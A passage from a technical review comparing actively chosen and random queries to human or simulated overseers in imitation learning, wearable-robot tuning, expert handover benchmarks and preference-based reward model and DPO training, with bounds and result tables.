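H · D² / Δ²

where H is the number of steps in the task, D measures how varied the candidate models are, and Δ is how much better than chance the person's answers are. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has a Δ of 0.3. If that falls to 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high.

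The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. Each action is either good or bad, so the system only needs to estimate whether the probability of "good" is above or below one half. Once its estimate of that probability is accurate to within Δ, it classifies every recorded action correctly.

This result holds only if one of the candidate models describes the person's answers exactly and the person does better than chance on every question. Kong and Yang compare their bound with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs far more reward labels, but not with asking random questions. The evidence that choosing questions beats asking at random therefore comes from the simulation.

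Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, analysed a system that meets situations one at a time and must decide immediately whether to ask. It asks when

margin ≤ 2γd

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The term d is the greatest distance there could be between the current model and any model that still fits the expert's answers, and γ is a constant. Suppose γ is 1 and the current model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, so the margin is 0.4. If d is 0.1, the system acts without asking, because no model that fits the expert's answers would give right the higher probability. If d is 0.25, the system asks.

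If the expert always favours the best action by a margin of at least ε, the number of queries is at most about E · log N / ε², where N is the number of candidate models. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which a learner that has nearly fitted all the earlier ones can still be wrong about the next. With such an expert, the number of queries hardly grows with the number of situations. But every situation in which the expert's margin is smaller than ε can add another query, and E can be almost as large as N when the models have little in common. Sekhari and colleagues proved that some dependence on a quantity like E is unavoidable in the worst case. The bound is therefore useful for simple models, such as weighted sums of a few features, but guarantees little for a large neural network.

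They also proved that, when the expert's actions are noisy, a system that learns only from recordings may need exponentially more recordings as the task gets longer. This is a strong argument for asking an expert during training, but it also applies to asking at random moments.

The largest recent saving in time was found with simulated users of wearable robots. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers a device whose settings affect several outcomes for its user, such as effort and walking speed. The user tries a new setting and says whether the outcome was better than the last one. The paper's method, Boundary Lookahead, predicts how much each possible trial would reduce uncertainty about a set of other settings that the system can't yet rank.

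Boundary Lookahead needed 413 queries to predict a user's preferences with 10% error. Random choice needed 958, and choosing by mutual information, the expected information gain from a single answer, needed 563. If each query takes two minutes, Boundary Lookahead saves each user about 18 hours compared with random choice. However, 413 queries would still take almost 14 hours, and no real person has tried the method. On a test set without the closest comparisons, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries.

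Asking fewer questions saves time only if the chosen questions don't take much longer to answer than random ones. With Kong and Yang's figures, selection stops saving time when a chosen question takes 2.9 times as long as a random one, and with Park and Collins's, when it takes 2.3 times as long. This matters less when someone is comparing settings on a wearable robot, since most of the time goes into trying each setting, than when someone has to study a difficult recording.

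### Handing control to an unfamiliar expert

The broadest test of requests for help during operation gives much less support for choosing when to ask over asking at random. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a set of tests in which a policy called the novice can hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. The novice trains on one group of tasks and is tested on another, such as mazes of a different size. Neither the expert nor the new tasks are available during training, so the developer has to choose a rule for requesting help without seeing how the novice and expert work together.

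The score for each step is the reward minus a price for using the expert:

score = R − α·R̄·q

R is the reward for that step, R̄ is the average reward per step when the expert works alone, and q is 1 if the expert has control and 0 otherwise. α ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the size of the penalty for using the expert. If an expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. At an α of 0.5, each expert step reduces the score by 0.1 points, so 20 of them reduce it by 2 points. Danesh and colleagues tested each rule at several values of α and combined the results, so a good rule had to work with both small and large penalties.

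To choose a threshold without the expert, the researchers ran trials on the training tasks, using a half-trained version of the novice in place of the novice and the fully trained novice in place of the expert. They kept the threshold that scored best. This method requires knowing roughly how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where the trials didn't resemble the real test.

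They evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Some methods requested help when the novice's confidence was low, and others when a detector classified the situation as unfamiliar. A third group used reinforcement learning with full access to the expert and the test tasks, to show what was achievable.

No method won consistently, and even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Requesting help at random, at a rate tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The simple confidence scores did significantly better than the detector of unfamiliar situations in 10 environments.

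The practical methods also fell far short of the best achievable results. Replacing the rehearsal with a test under the real conditions made little difference in most environments, so badly chosen thresholds weren't the main problem. Replacing the rules with ones learned on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 environments. A threshold on a single number was apparently too simple to identify when the novice needed help.

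The novice's internal signals were also a poor guide. In 15 environments, the learned rules worked better when given the raw observation as well as the novice's encoding or action probabilities. Training a policy to work alone does not reward it for encoding whether someone else could do better.

Random requests did well partly because their rate was tuned. If a novice fails almost everywhere in a new environment, how much help it gets may matter more than when it gets it. The score also doesn't penalize switching control between the novice and the expert. A rule that requests help on a random half of steps switches control about 50 times in 100 steps. The experts in YRC-Bench were programs, but a person would find this exhausting, and every handover would count in the burden formula used for ThriftyDAgger.

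In R2-VLA's tests, using a learned signal to decide when to ask the expert clearly beat asking at random at the same rate. R2-VLA could train the signal on expert demonstrations and calibrate it with the expert's help, which the rules of YRC-Bench forbid.

### Choosing which answers to compare

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on human pairwise comparisons, asking about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, the agents performed better when the pairs were chosen at random instead. Kong and Yang nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that active selection is better.

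Recent results are also mixed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A model trained on 256,000 problems that the paper's method selected from a pool of more than a million did significantly better than one trained on the same number chosen at random.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several rules for selecting pairs of answers. They had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of reward models to estimate how good each answer was. Each rule then picked two of the answers, and another language model judged them. They used the results to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The table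 shows how much each model's benchmark score improved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the rule chose a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain in fine-tuned model | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
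| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, asking about the most uncertain pair was worse than asking at random. For the reward model, the difference between the two methods was within the range that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap was much better than random for both. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for large gaps gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs.

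This is a different kind of success from the one that active learning theory predicts. If one answer is obviously better, the system can already predict the judgement, so asking for it gains little information. But the pair is still a good training example because it shows the language model a clear difference. The rule in the last row of the table used no judgements and simply assumed that the larger model's answer was better, yet for fine-tuning it beat every method that asked questions. Much of the benefit of selection here therefore seems to come from better examples rather than more informative answers.

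The row for the best and worst of 30 shows why methods should be compared at equal effort. For the same number of prompts, that rule is far better than random choice, but it needed 15 times as many judgements.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no consistent benefit from selection when all the candidate answers came from the model in training. The selection method kept the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then chose pairs of answers with a large difference in the reward the model implicitly gave them. The table shows some of the results for training models to be harmless. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, and the change in general ability is in percentage points on seven standard benchmarks.

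| Judge and trained model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave higher win rates, while selected pairs gave slightly better general ability. Selection helped most when training was prone to collapse, as with Gemma-2B and the weak DeBERTa judge. Each figure averages only three runs, so one collapsed run can account for most of a difference.

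Win rates can also be misleading. In one Gemma run with another judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%.

Choosing the questions made each round of asking and training take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. It usually didn't reduce the number of judgements needed, though three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved a person an hour.

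Both studies favoured pairs with large gaps, so their results probably differ because the answers came from different sources. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad answers, which gives a selection rule more pairs with large gaps to choose from than the more similar answers of a single model. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion. Neither study shows what would happen with the much larger models that leading companies train.

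### What makes selection fail

Choosing questions well depends on a good estimate of what the system doesn't know. When Park and Collins increased the number of outcomes, choosing queries by mutual information eventually took more queries than choosing them at random. They suggest that the method favored remote combinations of outcomes where the models disagreed only because they had no data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many selection methods approximate the reward model with a simpler one near its current estimate, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are.

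A system can also be uncertain about choices that don't matter. Erskine and colleagues found almost no benefit from selection in a taxi game with many good routes. The learning score was 209.8 with selected feedback and 209.2 with random feedback. In a frozen-lake game where every successful route passed through a few narrow gates, the score was 26.4 with selected feedback and 19.1 with random feedback. A method based on the value of information would skip questions about which of several equally good routes to take.

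The hardest questions also tend to get the least reliable answers, since a person who finds two options almost equal may choose differently the next day. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. In Park and Collins's simulation, however, more noise increased the number of queries every method needed, but also increased the relative advantage of selection over random choice. Their measure builds on expected information gain, so it can avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise.

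Studies differ on how difficult the best questions are. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends training reward models on pairs that differ moderately in reward and are spread widely across the representation. In Melikidze and colleagues' test, looking for the largest differences worked best.

Spreading questions across different situations matters because the most uncertain cases are often near-duplicates. If a robot's policy is uncertain about a half-open door, its 50 most uncertain camera frames may all show that door, and one answer would settle most of them. A random sample of 50 frames from different runs would include other situations. LICORICE performed worse in the door-and-key game without its step for removing near-duplicates, even though it still selected questions by disagreement.

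The model being trained can also limit how much well-chosen questions help. Park and Collins found that a reward model restricted to weighted sums never got its error down to 10%, however well they chose its questions, because the simulated users' preferences were more complicated than a weighted sum. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about did more damage than including irrelevant ones. In the concept reward model, better-chosen questions improved the concepts but not the predictions of which answer people preferred.

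Data that are good for one model may be bad for another. *ActiveDPO* describes two versions of the same language model, fine-tuned on different data and then trained on each of the same three sets of preferences. One set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. A developer who reuses the selected answers for next year's model may therefore lose the benefit of having selected them, whereas a random sample isn't tailored to any model.

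Finally, nearly all these comparisons used programs or language models as overseers. Erskine and colleagues' four simulated trainers made mistakes, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, but each was equally accurate on easy and difficult questions. A real person would probably do worse on the difficult ones, which selection methods choose most often. People also tire, as Anthropic's testers did when they refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. An hour of difficult questions may tire someone faster than an hour of random ones, most of which are easy. If so, a simulation with a tireless overseer overstates the benefit of selection, especially in long sessions.
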